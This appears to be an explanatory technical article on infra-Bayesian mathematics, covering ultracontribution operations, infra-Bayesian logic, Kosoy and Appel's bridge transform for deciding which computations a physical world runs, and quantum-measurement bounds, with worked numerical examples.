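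### Operations on ultracontributions

The pushforward is one of a few operations that build new beliefs from old ones. Given a function s from X to Y, the pushforward s_*Θ moves the mass on each x to s(x) and adds up the mass that lands on the same point. A loss function l on Y then has the value (s_*Θ)(l) = Θ(l ∘ s), where l ∘ s applies s first and then l. If s merges black and yellow into one outcome, "not red", the pushforward of the urn belief has 1/3 on red and 2/3 on "not red". The uncertainty about t disappears because t only affects how the 2/3 is divided between black and yellow.

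Projection is the pushforward along the map that drops one part of a pair. If Θ is a belief about pairs (x, y), its projection to X contains the marginals of its members, which describe x alone.

Total uncertainty ⊤_X is the set of all contributions on X. Under ⊤_X, the value of l is its maximum over X, since Murphy can put all the mass on the worst outcome. Under ⊤_E, Murphy can put mass only on outcomes in E.

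The semidirect product combines a belief about x with a belief about y that depends on x. Let Ξ assign an ultracontribution on Y to every x. The product Θ ⋉ Ξ has the value

(Θ ⋉ Ξ)(l) = Θ(x ↦ Ξ(x)(l(x, ·))).

Murphy finds the worst loss for each x and then makes the worst choice about x. In terms of sets, Murphy picks a member θ of Θ and a member κ(x) of each Ξ(x), and the pair (x, y) gets mass θ(x) · κ(x)(y). If a fair coin decides whether someone draws from the Ellsberg urn or from an urn known to hold thirty balls of each colour, the ultraprobability of black is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2.

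The order matters even when Ξ(x) is the same for every x. Suppose an agent loses 1 if two coins match, where one coin is fair and the agent has total uncertainty about the other. If the fair coin comes first, Murphy can make the other coin match it every time, so the highest expected loss is 1. If the uncertain coin comes first, Murphy has to choose without seeing the fair one, so the expected loss is 1/2.

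For a law W, the product ⊤ ⋉ W is a joint belief about policies and histories, where ⊤ represents total uncertainty over policies. In Newcomb's problem, the agent updated this belief on its own choice. Intersecting the belief with "the agent one-boxes" has the same effect as that update, because the cases the intersection removes carry no loss.

The free product combines beliefs about x and y without any assumption about how they are related. It contains every contribution on pairs whose projections belong to the two original beliefs. For two fair coins, the full distributions in the free product have the form

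P(both heads) = P(both tails) = p, P(heads, tails) = P(tails, heads) = 1/2 − p, with 0 ≤ p ≤ 1/2.

| Event | If the coins are independent | Ultraprobability in the free product | Lower probability in the free product |
|---|---|---|---|
| both heads | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| the coins match | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| at least one head | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| the first coin lands heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The coins are independent when p = 1/4. The free product also allows them to always match (p = 1/2) or never match (p = 0).

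The Born rule gives the probabilities of measurement results in quantum mechanics, but only for one observable at a time. The model in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore uses a free product to join the Born probabilities for each observable of the universe, which leaves all correlations between observables unspecified.

In ordinary probability theory, a joint distribution can always be split into a marginal and a conditional distribution, but an ultracontribution cannot always be split this way. The two fair coins are a counterexample. Suppose their free product were a semidirect product, with the second coin depending on the first. The free product allows the coins always to match and also never to match, so after either result of the first coin, Murphy must be able to make the second land heads for certain. A semidirect product lets Murphy choose separately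 after each result, so he could make the second coin land heads every time, which contradicts the free product's requirement that it be fair.

### Reading beliefs as a logic

Intersecting beliefs combines their constraints, much as "and" combines statements. Kosoy proposed taking this similarity literally and treating ultracontributions as the meanings of statements in a logic. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* works out the proposal in detail. One statement implies another if its set is contained in the other's, and the connectives have these meanings:

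| Logic | Ultracontributions |
|---|---|
| A and B | the intersection of A and B |
| A or B | the convex hull of their union |
| true | ⊤, the set of all contributions |
| false | ⊥, the set {0} |
| for some x, A(x, y) | the projection of A to y |

As in classical logic, the conjunction of ⊤_E and ⊤_F is ⊤_(E∩F), and their disjunction is ⊤_(E∪F). Beliefs with probabilities, however, can contradict each other in part. If one belief assigns probability 0.2 to a coin landing heads and another assigns 0.6, their conjunction contains every contribution with mass at most 0.2 on heads and at most 0.4 on tails. The largest total mass is therefore 0.6, and it rises smoothly to 1 as the two probabilities approach each other. With credal sets, the intersection would stay empty until the probabilities were equal.

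The distributive law of classical logic fails here, so "A and (B or C)" is not always equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". Let A be the belief that a coin is fair, B that it lands heads for certain and C that it lands tails for certain. "B or C" is the set of all contributions, so "A and (B or C)" is just A, which contains the full distribution (1/2, 1/2). But "A and B" has at most 1/2 on heads and nothing on tails, while "A and C" has at most 1/2 on tails and nothing on heads. Mixtures of these have a total mass of at most 1/2, so "(A and B) or (A and C)" does not contain (1/2, 1/2).

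Modularity, a weaker law, also fails. It requires that "D or (C and A)" be equivalent to "(D or C) and A" whenever D implies A. Let D be "A and B" from the same example. Every point in "D or (C and A)" again has a total mass of at most 1/2, but "(D or C) and A" contains the point (1/4, 1/2), which has a mass of 3/4. The logic also has no general way to express "if A, then B" as a statement of its own.

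Kosoy hoped that the unusual structure would make some problems easier. In classical propositional logic, checking whether a list of statements is consistent is NP-hard. She conjectured that it takes only polynomial time for affine beliefs, those whose credal sets are defined by linear equations. Her evidence comes from a similar logic in which each statement stands for a subspace of a vector space. The method she suggested assigns each statement a number from 0 to 1 for its share of the dimensions, and checks whether these numbers can satisfy linear conditions such as

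x(A and B) + x(A or B) = x(A) + x(B).

Every consistent list passes this test, but she had no complete proof that every list that passes is consistent.

The main purpose of the logic is to measure how simple a hypothesis is. AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent, has a prior that covers all computable environments and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. An infra-Bayesian counterpart could describe each hypothesis as a list of logical statements and give shorter lists more weight. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* shows how to write down environments with hidden states in this language. In one example, the environment switches between two states, A and B, at every step, except that it may stay in its current state with probability up to 1/3. The statement for what follows A is "certainly B, or a coin that picks B with probability 2/3". An agent that starts in A and observes nothing knows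 less and less about which state it is in.

| Steps taken | Probability of being in A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1/3 |
| 2 | 4/9 to 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 19/27 |

The part of the range that the agent can exclude shrinks by a factor of 2/3 with every step.

This example needs only first-order logic on finite sets, where the interpretation works. Kosoy's original proposal was for a higher-order logic, in which statements can also be about other statements. The meanings of such statements are beliefs about the space of all ultracontributions, which is infinite even if there are only two outcomes. The proposal requires every operation of the logic to be continuous, but conjunction is not continuous on infinite spaces. For example, suppose the points xₙ approach x without reaching it. Then the beliefs "the outcome is xₙ" approach the belief "the outcome is x". But the conjunction of "the outcome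 is xₙ" with "the outcome is x" is false for every n, while replacing xₙ with its limit x makes the conjunction "the outcome is x". "For all" has a similar problem.

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* tries several other kinds of spaces and maps, but none satisfies all the requirements. It leaves open whether the obstacle is technical or more fundamental. An infra-Bayesian version of AIXI could avoid the logic by describing hypotheses with oracle machines, which are programs that can consult an outside source of answers. Each program would represent the closed convex hull of all the environments it produces with different oracles, and its length would measure the hypothesis's complexity.

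## How does the bridge transform decide which computations a world runs?

The agents described so far have a fixed boundary across which they send actions and receive observations, and a hypothesis only has to predict the observations. Kosoy and Appel call such agents Cartesian. A real agent is a physical object, and the laws of physics don't single it out. The problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it is called naturalized induction. Kosoy credited it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

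Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform takes a belief that links the outputs of programs to the state of the physical world, and derives from it which programs the world runs. The agent can then find itself by checking whether the world runs the agent's source code, and on which inputs.

### What bridge rules cost

A physical theory describes particles or quantum fields, but a Cartesian agent needs to predict observations, such as the pixels of its camera. The agent must add bridge rules to use the theory. These rules translate physical states into observations and the agent's actions into physical events.

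Bridge rules make hypotheses longer, and a simplicity prior roughly halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rules probably take more bits than the laws of physics, so an agent with this prior gives little weight to the true description. The agent also initially has no more reason to think it is a robot than a clump of dust in outer space, because the rules for reading observations off either are about equally long.

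Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners can do much worse than Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction should learn even a long bridge rule quickly, because it makes only about as many serious mistakes as the true hypothesis has bits. But an agent that has to guess a password of n binary digits, and finds out only whether each guess is right, may need 2ⁿ attempts.

Long bridge rules also leave room for manipulation. Suppose intelligent beings in another universe simulate the agent and store its simulated observations in an easily described physical quantity. The bridge rules for that universe are then short. If this makes the simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, the agent initially considers it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The simulators can then make the agent expect whatever would lead it to act in their favour.

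Another problem with bridge rules is that they give the observer a special place in the world. Consider the hypothesis that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles whenever someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. This event is easy to describe in terms of observations, so the hypothesis is barely longer than ordinary physics, and a Cartesian agent takes it seriously. In physical terms, the event concerns one complicated object among many, and a law of nature that mentioned it would be very contrived.

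Finally, a Cartesian agent can't reason about its own origin. Its hypotheses take its existence for granted, so its existence can't be evidence for any of them. The theory of evolution, by contrast, gains support from explaining why people exist, and people use it to predict that heavy antibiotic use will produce resistant bacteria.

### Programs, physical states and what links them

Let R be a finite list of programs whose outputs are symbols from a finite alphabet Σ. A computational universe y assigns an output to every program on the list, and Γ = Σ^R is the set of all such assignments. Ten programs with one-bit outputs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 computational universes. Most of them contain mathematical errors, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which ones. Some programs never halt, but every universe in Γ still assigns them outputs. Kosoy told Filan that this is harmless because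 the agent will never have evidence about those outputs.

Let Φ be the set of possible physical states. A state can cover the whole history of the world, and each hypothesis may use its own Φ, so one hypothesis can describe tennis balls and another atoms. A hypothesis is an ultradistribution Θ on Γ × Φ, a joint belief about computations and physics. For instance, if a computer is about to run a program and show the result, Θ leaves both the program's output and the number on the screen open but requires them to agree. The agent doesn't need to know such links in advance, because its prior covers many hypotheses with different links, and its evidence favours some over others.

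The programs include the agent's own source code G, and G(h) computes the agent's next action from a history h. Suppose the agent enters a room that is either red or green, then raises its left or right hand. There are four computational universes, LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the output of G(red) and the second is the output of G(green).

In a world where the agent enters only a red room, the physical state determines the first letter but not the second. If the agent raises its left hand, the computational universes compatible with the world are LL and LR. The transform uses a set α of this kind to record what physics determines about computations.

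| α | What the physical world determines |
|---|---|
| {LL, LR, RL, RR} | nothing about either computation |
| {LL, LR} | G(red) is L |
| {LL, RL} | G(green) is L |
| {LL} | both outputs are L |
| {LL, RR} | the outputs are the same, but not what they are |

A computation is realized if every universe in α assigns it the same output. In the last row, neither computation is realized, although the world determines a fact about the pair. A computation with more than two possible outputs can be partly realized, if α rules out some of them but leaves more than one.

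A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room exactly when G(red) is realized. In Kosoy's informal version, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. If a hypothesis includes the agent in a red room, the world it describes depends on what G(red) returns. A hypothesis may also predict that the agent will see both rooms. If no computation of G is realized, the agent doesn't exist in that world and can more or less ignore it.

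The agent needs no separate bridge rules, because its source code provides the link. The towel is also no longer special, because a law that changed whenever this agent saw black would have to include a description of the agent's program.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. If the answer is 16 in one universe in α and 42 in another, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer. So nobody has computed it on a working calculator or in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

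The set α doesn't record how many times the world runs a computation. Kosoy thinks this number isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms that run the same program look like two copies. But there is no clear point at which two copies become one as we go from those servers to servers side by side, and then to a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

### The definition

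The bridge transform turns Θ into a belief about triples (y, α, x), where y is a computational universe, α is a set of them and x is a physical state. Write 2^Γ for the set of all subsets of Γ. A contribution θ on Γ × 2^Γ × Φ belongs to the transform Br(Θ) if and only if

1. θ has mass only on triples with y in α, and
2. for every map s from Γ to Γ, pr(χ · (s × id)_* θ) is in Θ.

The first condition requires the actual computational universe to be compatible with the physical world. The second describes a test in three steps:

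- (s × id)_* replaces y with s(y) in every triple and leaves α and x alone.
- χ deletes the mass on any triple where s(y) is outside α.
- pr drops α, which leaves a contribution on pairs (y, x).

Changing the outputs of programs in any way that stays within α, while keeping the physical state fixed, must give a result that the original belief Θ already allowed. If a change of output would lead outside Θ, the physical world depends on that output, and α has to be smaller.

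### One program and one physical bit

In the simplest case, there is one program with output 0 or 1, and the physical state is also 0 or 1. Γ is {0, 1}, and the program is unrealized when α = {0, 1}. There are four maps s: one leaves the output alone, one swaps 0 and 1, one always gives 0 and one always gives 1.

Suppose first that the physical state copies the output. Θ then contains every contribution with mass only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the first number is the output and the second is the state. To test whether the program could be unrealized, put some mass on (0, 0) with α = {0, 1}. The map that always gives 1 moves this mass to (1, 0). The mass stays because 1 is in α, but Θ allows no mass on (1, 0), so the test fails however small the mass is. With α = {0}, the same map sends the output outside α, so the mass disappears and leaves the zero contribution, which is in Θ. Output 1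 works the same way, so the program is certainly realized.

If the physical state stores the opposite bit, Θ allows only (0, 1) and (1, 0). Changing the output from 0 to 1 while the state stays at 1 gives (1, 1), which Θ rules out. The program is again certainly realized, because an inverted copy of the output still determines it.

In the equal mixture of these two beliefs, each contribution puts a total of at most 1/2 on the matching pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and at most 1/2 on the opposite pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose the output is 0, the state is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and α = {0, 1}. Changing the output to 1 moves half the mass from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the other half from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Both limits still hold, so this contribution passes.

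| Belief Θ | Triples tested | After changing output 0 to 1 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the state copies the output | (0, {0, 1}, 0) | mass 1 on (1, 0) | no |
| the state copies the output | (0, {0}, 0) | no mass left | yes |
| the state inverts the output | (0, {0, 1}, 1) | mass 1 on (1, 1) | no |
| the state inverts the output | (0, {0}, 1) | no mass left | yes |
| equal mixture | (0, {0, 1}, 0) and (0, {0, 1}, 1), 1/2 each | 1/2 on (1, 0) and 1/2 on (1, 1) | yes |

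In the mixture, the physical bit can be a fair coin whatever the program outputs. The bit may still encode the output, but reading it would require knowing which of the two beliefs is true. The transform therefore allows the program to be realized but doesn't require it to be.

### What the transform preserves

Dropping α from the members of Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ, so the transform adds information about which computations are realized without changing the agent's beliefs about outputs or physics. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* contains a short proof. The identity map is one of the maps s, so every member of Br(Θ) becomes a member of Θ once α is dropped. Conversely, any member of Θ can be extended by attaching α = {y} to each pair (y, x). A map s then either leaves y unchanged or moves it outside α, which removes its mass. The remaining contribution lies below the original,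 so it is in Θ.

This proof also shows that a world in which every program is realized is always among the possibilities. More generally, if the transform allows a contribution, it also allows the same contribution with a smaller α, as long as α still contains y. Shrinking α means that physics determines more, and this can only make the test easier to pass, because more mass disappears. The agent can therefore be certain that a computation is realized, but never that it is not.

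Kosoy and Appel want this property, downward closure, because any description of the world may leave out small details that depend on further computations. Downward closure leads to their controversial monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer fewer computations. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* renames the original operation the liberal bridge transform and proposes a conservative one that does not lead to this principle.

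α also has an upper limit. If a triple (y, α, x) has positive mass in some member of Br(Θ), Θ must allow the state x together with every universe in α. To prove this for a universe y′ in α, we use the map that sends everything to y′. This moves the mass on the triple to (y′, x), so Θ must allow that pair. For example, when a working calculator's screen shows 63, α can't contain a universe in which 7 × 9 is 42.

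This limit depends only on what is impossible. Suppose a lamp lights up 90% of the time if the program outputs 0 and 10% of the time if it outputs 1. A lit lamp is possible with either output, but the difference in probabilities still affects the transform, because the overlap between the two distributions limits the probability that the program is unrealized.

### More detail and more knowledge

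If Θ₁ is a subset of Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) is a subset of Br(Θ₂), so a more informative belief about the same states gives a more informative transform. A finer physical description has a similar effect. A coarser description can lose realized computations but can't create any. In the one-bit mixture, suppose a second physical bit records whether the first one copies or inverts the output. The two bits together determine the output, so the program is certainly realized. If the description omits the second bit, we have the original mixture again, and the program may be unrealized.

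Some details can be added to the physical state without the agent learning anything more about which computations are realized. For example, a photograph of a calculator's screen depends on the sum only through what the screen shows.

The same example explains how to treat a prior over several hypotheses. Mixing hypotheses with the same states before the transform may lose information, as it did with copying and inverting. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis separately, drop its physical states and only then take the average:

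Br(prior) = Σᵢ ζᵢ · pr Br(Θᵢ),

where ζᵢ is the weight of hypothesis Θᵢ and pr now keeps y and α. This is equivalent to mixing first if each physical state carries a label for its hypothesis, since the label prevents the loss.

The transform is also idempotent. If the agent discards Φ after the first application and treats α itself as the physical state, transforming the resulting belief gives the same α, apart from the smaller sets that downward closure always allows. So α keeps everything the physical description contained about computations.

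If the agent learns a mathematical fact, it can update before or after the transform. Let F be the set of computational universes in which the fact holds. Updating Θ on F and then transforming it gives the same result as transforming Θ, keeping the triples with y in F, and intersecting each α with F. A related result lets the agent leave out redundant programs. For example, if one program always outputs the opposite of another, the agent can drop the first from the list and work out its output from the second's when needed.

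The transform is continuous when all the sets are finite, so a small change in Θ makes only a small change in Br(Θ). Kosoy (2021) proves this in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* by rewriting the transform as a chain of simpler operations. For each map s, the chain collects the contributions that pass the test, then intersects these collections. Intersection is continuous here because small changes in two beliefs can change their intersection by at most the larger change times the number of points in the space.

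That bound does not cover infinite spaces, where continuity can fail. Suppose a particle's position is 0 if a program outputs 0 and 1/n if it outputs 1. However large n is, the position determines the output, and the program is certainly realized. But as n grows, the belief approaches one in which the particle is at 0 whatever the program outputs, and under that belief the program may be unrealized. Kosoy and Appel report that a weaker property, Scott continuity, still appears to hold.

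### Why one probability distribution is not enough

If the transform is applied to a single probability distribution, as an ordinary Bayesian would use, the result is close to useless because almost every program comes out as realized.

Suppose the agent gives each output of a one-bit program a probability of 1/2, and the physical world has nothing to do with the program. Θ consists of this distribution and everything below it. If the program were certain to be unrealized, α would be {0, 1} for both outputs. The map that always gives 0 would then put mass 1 on output 0, but Θ allows only 1/2. The contribution fails the test even though the physical world never changed. A single distribution fixes the probability of each output, so the agent can't change outputs freely and stay within its belief.

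The transform still contains contributions that put some mass m on the program being unrealized, but the maps that always give 0 and always give 1 limit the total mass of any such contribution to 1 − m. A full probability distribution has total mass 1, so every one in the transform treats the program as realized.

The problem disappears if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. Θ then contains two distributions with the same physical world, one in which the output is certainly 0 and one in which it is certainly 1. Changing the output turns one into the other, so the program may be unrealized. Kosoy has explained that asking whether the universe runs a program is meaningful only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the result. For a program whose result the agent already knows, such as 2 + 2, the answer is always yes.

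The agent's choices raise the same difficulty. As the cosmic ray example showed, the agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own actions.

### Does the definition rest on more than its properties?

Kosoy and Appel admit that the idea of changing outputs freely didn't originally motivate their definition. They defend the definition mostly on the grounds that the resulting transform has the properties they wanted. This argument is weaker than a derivation because other definitions may share many of those properties. For example, the conservative transform is also idempotent.

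*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a more direct reason. It starts from the principle that one can't be confident of a computation's result unless the computation is realized. Suppose there are three computational universes and a belief allows the case where universe 1 is true and α = {1, 2, 3}. It must then also allow the cases where universe 2 or universe 3 is true, with the same α. A belief about y and α satisfies this principle exactly when each of its members passes the bridge transform's test, with α taking the place of the physical state. The test therefore expresses a claim about what "realized" means, which one can accept or reject on its own merits.

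Testing every map from Γ to Γ may still look unprincipled. With three one-bit programs, there are already 8⁸ = 16,777,216 maps, and most of them scramble all the outputs at once. The proofs of the main properties often need only a few. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* uses the map that changes nothing to recover Θ, and maps that send every universe to the same one to limit α. Kosoy also proves that the agent learns at least as much when it treats a group of programs as mathematics as when it treats them as part of physics, and that proof needs maps that change only some programs' outputs.

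The one-bit case suggests that a smaller collection of maps would be too permissive. Suppose the physical state is a fair coin. The agent's belief allows the output to be always 0, always 1, always equal to the coin, or a mixture of these, but it doesn't allow the output to be always the opposite of the coin. Consider the claim that the output always equals the coin but the program is unrealized. The map that changes nothing and the two constant maps lead only to patterns that the belief allows, so the claim would pass if these were the only maps. The swap leads to the forbidden pattern, so the full definition rejects the claim. This seems right, because the belief ties the output to the coin.

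Allowing even more maps would make the test too strict. If the new output could also depend on the physical state, one could change an output of 0 to match an unrelated coin. A belief that the output and the coin are independent rules out this match, so the test would reject the case in which the program is certainly unrealized. Letting s be any function of the computational universe, but not of the physical state, avoids both errors, though other choices might also work.

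### Is there a fact about which computations are realized?

The bridge transform depends on Θ, which is somebody's belief, even though physicalism is supposed to describe the world without favouring any observer. If Θ includes a mathematical fact, every α is consistent with that fact, whether or not anything in the world computed it. In the two-room example, suppose the agent learns that it would raise its left hand in a green room. Its α shrinks from {LL, LR} to {LL}, and G(green) now counts as realized although the world contains no green room.

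Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the physical world. Once it has learned the fact, its own physical state records that fact, so the output of G(green) does affect the world. A second agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist must also agree that the fact becomes manifest if the first agent learns it. They conclude only that realization may be objective in some sense. Kosoy told Filan that she expects a theorem like Aumann's, which says that rational agents with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. She conjectures that this holds for physicalists in the same universe, because they don't privilege their own viewpoints.

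The reply is more convincing for facts that an agent has worked out than for facts that a hypothesis assumes, since no physical process need have recorded the assumed ones. It also makes a short proof count for as much as a full simulation when the output is a single bit. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that an agent can often know something about a result without running the computation. For example, a man may know that he would dislike being kissed in a thunderstorm without anyone simulating his brain in detail. This distinction helps when the output is a detailed description of his reaction, since his knowledge leaves many such outputs possible, but not when the only output is which hand to raise.

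Another complaint is that the formalism gives consistent answers without removing the confusion behind the questions. In an exchange with Kosoy, one critic asked whether logic or physics comes first, and whether a person who drinks alcohol starts running a different algorithm. He called the theory a plausible guess, but could not see how his intuitions about when a physical process reflects a logical one led to the claim that a hypothesis is a belief about Γ × Φ. To him, taking the theory seriously seemed to require believing that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state.

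Kosoy replied that she instead judges a philosophical claim by whether it supports an elegant, coherent mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories. If the theory fails to meet a requirement, she asks whether meeting it is provably impossible. She considers a claim's ability to explain people's intuitions useful evidence, but thinks the details of human psychology make that evidence noisy.

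By her standard, the results on finite sets support the transform, although they can't resolve the critic's objection. He could read Γ as only a list of what the agent doesn't know about mathematics. But Kosoy and Appel also define what the agent values in terms of y and α, so an agent that adopts their theory has to treat the realized computations as what matters in the world.

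## How tightly can the ultraprobability of an event be bounded?

In the bridge transform of any ultradistribution, the ultraprobability that a given program is realized is 1, so it is uninformative. The ultraprobability that the program is not realized depends on the ultradistribution, and it has an exact formula for one program with two possible outputs. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* bounds this second ultraprobability for an agent that makes quantum measurements.

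### Why only non-realization is informative

The previous section showed that the transform always allows physics to determine the output of every program. An ultradistribution contains at least one full probability distribution, so Murphy can give this case a mass of 1, which gives "this program is realized" an ultraprobability of 1. Intuitively, the description of the world may have left out a computer that runs the program.

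Murphy, however, can leave a program unrealized only if the physical world could have been the same with a different output from the program. The ultraprobability of non-realization measures how often this is possible, and 1 minus this ultraprobability is the lower probability that the world runs the program.

### One program with two outputs

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has total uncertainty about which. If the output is 0, the physical state x follows the distribution φ(0). If it is 1, x follows φ(1). The program is unrealized when α = {0, 1}. The claim is that

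ultraprobability of "not realized" = Σ min(φ(0)(x), φ(1)(x)) = 1 − ½ Σ |φ(0)(x) − φ(1)(x)|,

where the sums run over all physical states x. The first sum is the overlap of the two distributions. The last term is their total variation distance.

For the upper limit, take any contribution in the bridge transform, and let m(x) be the total mass it puts on the state x with α = {0, 1}, across all outputs.

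1. The map that always gives 0 moves all of m(x) to the pair (0, x). None of it disappears, because 0 is in α.
2. The result must belong to Θ. The members of Θ that put all their mass on output 0 are exactly the contributions below φ(0), so m(x) ≤ φ(0)(x).
3. The map that always gives 1 shows in the same way that m(x) ≤ φ(1)(x).
4. So m(x) is at most the smaller of the two, and the total is at most the overlap.

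Murphy can reach this limit by putting the mass min(φ(0)(x), φ(1)(x)) on output 0 with α = {0, 1}. Two of the four maps from Γ to Γ leave this mass on output 0, where it does not exceed φ(0). The other two move it to output 1, where it does not exceed φ(1), so the contribution satisfies every condition. The second form of the formula follows because min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|)/2 and each distribution sums to 1.

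For example, let φ(0) = (0.7, 0.3) and φ(1) = (0.4, 0.6). The overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the total variation distance is 0.3. The program may be unrealized with probability up to 0.7, so the agent can be sure that the world runs it with probability at least 0.3.

| Physical state if the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | Ultraprobability of "not realized" | Lower probability of "realized" |
|---|---|---|---|
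| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The third row is the lamp from the previous section.

With three or more outputs, comparing them in pairs is not enough. Suppose output 0 gives (0.5, 0.5), output 1 gives (1, 0) and output 2 gives (0, 1). Output 0 overlaps with each of the others by only 0.5, but Murphy can choose output 0 and use α = {0, 1} in the first physical state and α = {0, 2} in the second. Both choices pass the test, and physics does not determine the output in either state, so the ultraprobability that the program is unrealized is 1. Extra alternatives give Murphy more ways to leave a program unrealized, which also matters in the quantum case.

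### An agent that measures a quantum world

In quantum mechanics, a system's state is a vector of length 1. A measurement divides the space of vectors into perpendicular parts, one for each possible result. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the squared length of the state's component in the corresponding part. Between measurements, the state changes by a unitary operation, which is reversible and preserves lengths and angles.

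Interpretations disagree about what happens during a measurement. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the state collapses to the component for the result the observer sees. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, there is no collapse, and every component survives as a separate branch with its own copy of the observer.

The agent in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step, it observes its environment, writes the result and its chosen action on the tape, and then acts. Each action applies a corresponding unitary operation to the environment. Writing on the tape is also reversible, because each new entry is added to what the cell holds instead of overwriting it. The agent and its environment therefore evolve unitarily as one system, without collapse. Policies are deterministic, but an agent can act randomly by consulting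 a quantum coin in its environment.

The agent's belief about this system takes four steps to build:

1. For each policy, the Born rule gives a distribution of results for every observable of the whole system, meaning anything one could measure about the agent and environment together at any time.
2. A free product joins these distributions without fixing any correlations, since quantum mechanics gives no joint distribution for observables that nobody can measure together.
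3. Total uncertainty over policies turns the result into a single belief about policies and physical states. A physical state is a list of results, one for each observable.
4. The bridge transform adds α, the set of policies compatible with the physical world.

The computational universes in this model are the agent's possible policies. A copy of the agent that has seen a history h is realized if all the policies in α respond to h in the same way. There are infinitely many observables, so the study applies the transform to every finite set of them and intersects the results. Adding an observable makes the physical description finer, so it can only lower the ultraprobability that a copy is unrealized.

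The benchmark is the Copenhagen probability of h. This probability is the same whether the state collapses after every observation or only once at the end, because the tape records each result.

### The bound on quantum events

Let the event E be a set of complete observation histories. The study's main theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the ultraprobability that the agent follows a given policy while no copy of it sees a history in E. Both bounds are functions of the Born probability of E alone. The ultraprobability is close to 1 when E is very unlikely under the Born rule and close to 0 when E is very likely. The theorem requires the agent to have at least two possible actions, since otherwise nothing in the world could depend on its policy.

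In a simple example, an agent makes one observation with two possible results and then takes one of two actions. The rare result has a Born probability of 0.01.

We get the upper limit by looking only at the tape. If the tape shows the rare result and the agent's response to it, every policy in α must be able to produce that record, so they all respond to the rare result in the same way. This means that a copy that saw the rare result is realized. Murphy can leave this copy out only when the tape shows the other result, which has probability 0.99.

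The lower bound comes from comparing the agent's policy π with a policy π′ that differs only in its response to the rare result.

1. The two policies leave the universe in states that share a component of squared length 0.99. The remaining components are perpendicular, because the tapes record different actions. The inner product of the two states is therefore 0.99.
2. For two quantum states with inner product c, no measurement produces distributions whose total variation distance is above √(1 − c²). Here that is √(1 − 0.9801), or about 0.141.
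3. For every observable, the distributions under π and π′ therefore overlap by at least 0.859.
4. The free product leaves correlations open, so Murphy can put a mass of 0.859 on α = {π, π′} and satisfy the limits for all observables at once.

With only two actions, 0.859 is also the exact value. Some measurement reaches the limit in step 2, so π′ allows no more than this. Every other policy that changes the response to the rare result also changes the response to the common one. These policies lead to a state perpendicular to the one under π, and a measurement can distinguish perpendicular states with certainty.

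| Born probability of the result | Exact ultraprobability that no copy sees it | Copenhagen probability that the agent does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.9986 | 0.999999 |
| 0.01 | 0.859 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The bound guarantees that a common result is almost certainly realized, since no distribution in the belief gives probability above 0.00005 to every copy missing a result with Born probability 0.99. The bound is much weaker for a rare result. If a result has a Born probability of one in a million, Murphy can choose a probability as high as 0.9986 of leaving out the copy that sees it, but he can also include that copy with probability 1, because realization always has ultraprobability 1.

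This difference affects how much the theorem shows about experience. A long series of measurements whose frequencies contradict the Born rule is a rare event, so the belief allows worlds in which almost certainly no copy sees one. Kosoy's later review of the study makes the stronger claim that, when decoherence holds, any statistical test the agent can run will confirm the Copenhagen probabilities in the limit, with probability 1, for all copies. That is true of the worlds with the fewest realized copies, but the belief also allows worlds in which some copy sees the deviant series. The extra copies make no difference to an agent whose loss never rises when more computations run, because Murphy gains nothing by adding them.

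### Why the agreement is not exact

The ultraprobability that no copy of the agent sees a result need not equal the Copenhagen probability that the agent doesn't see it. The study's counterexample is a single qubit, a system with two basic states, in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The agent measures the qubit and takes the same action whatever it sees. The Copenhagen probability of not seeing 0 is 1/2.

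The study then considers an observable of the qubit and the tape together, which has two results. The first has probability 2/3 under the agent's actual policy but 0 under both policies that respond to 0 with the other action. The second has probability 1/3 under the actual policy and 1 under those two. The overlap is 0 + 1/3, so the ultraprobability that no copy sees 0 is at most 1/3. The exact value is 1 − √3/2, or about 0.134, which is lower because other observables separate the policies better.

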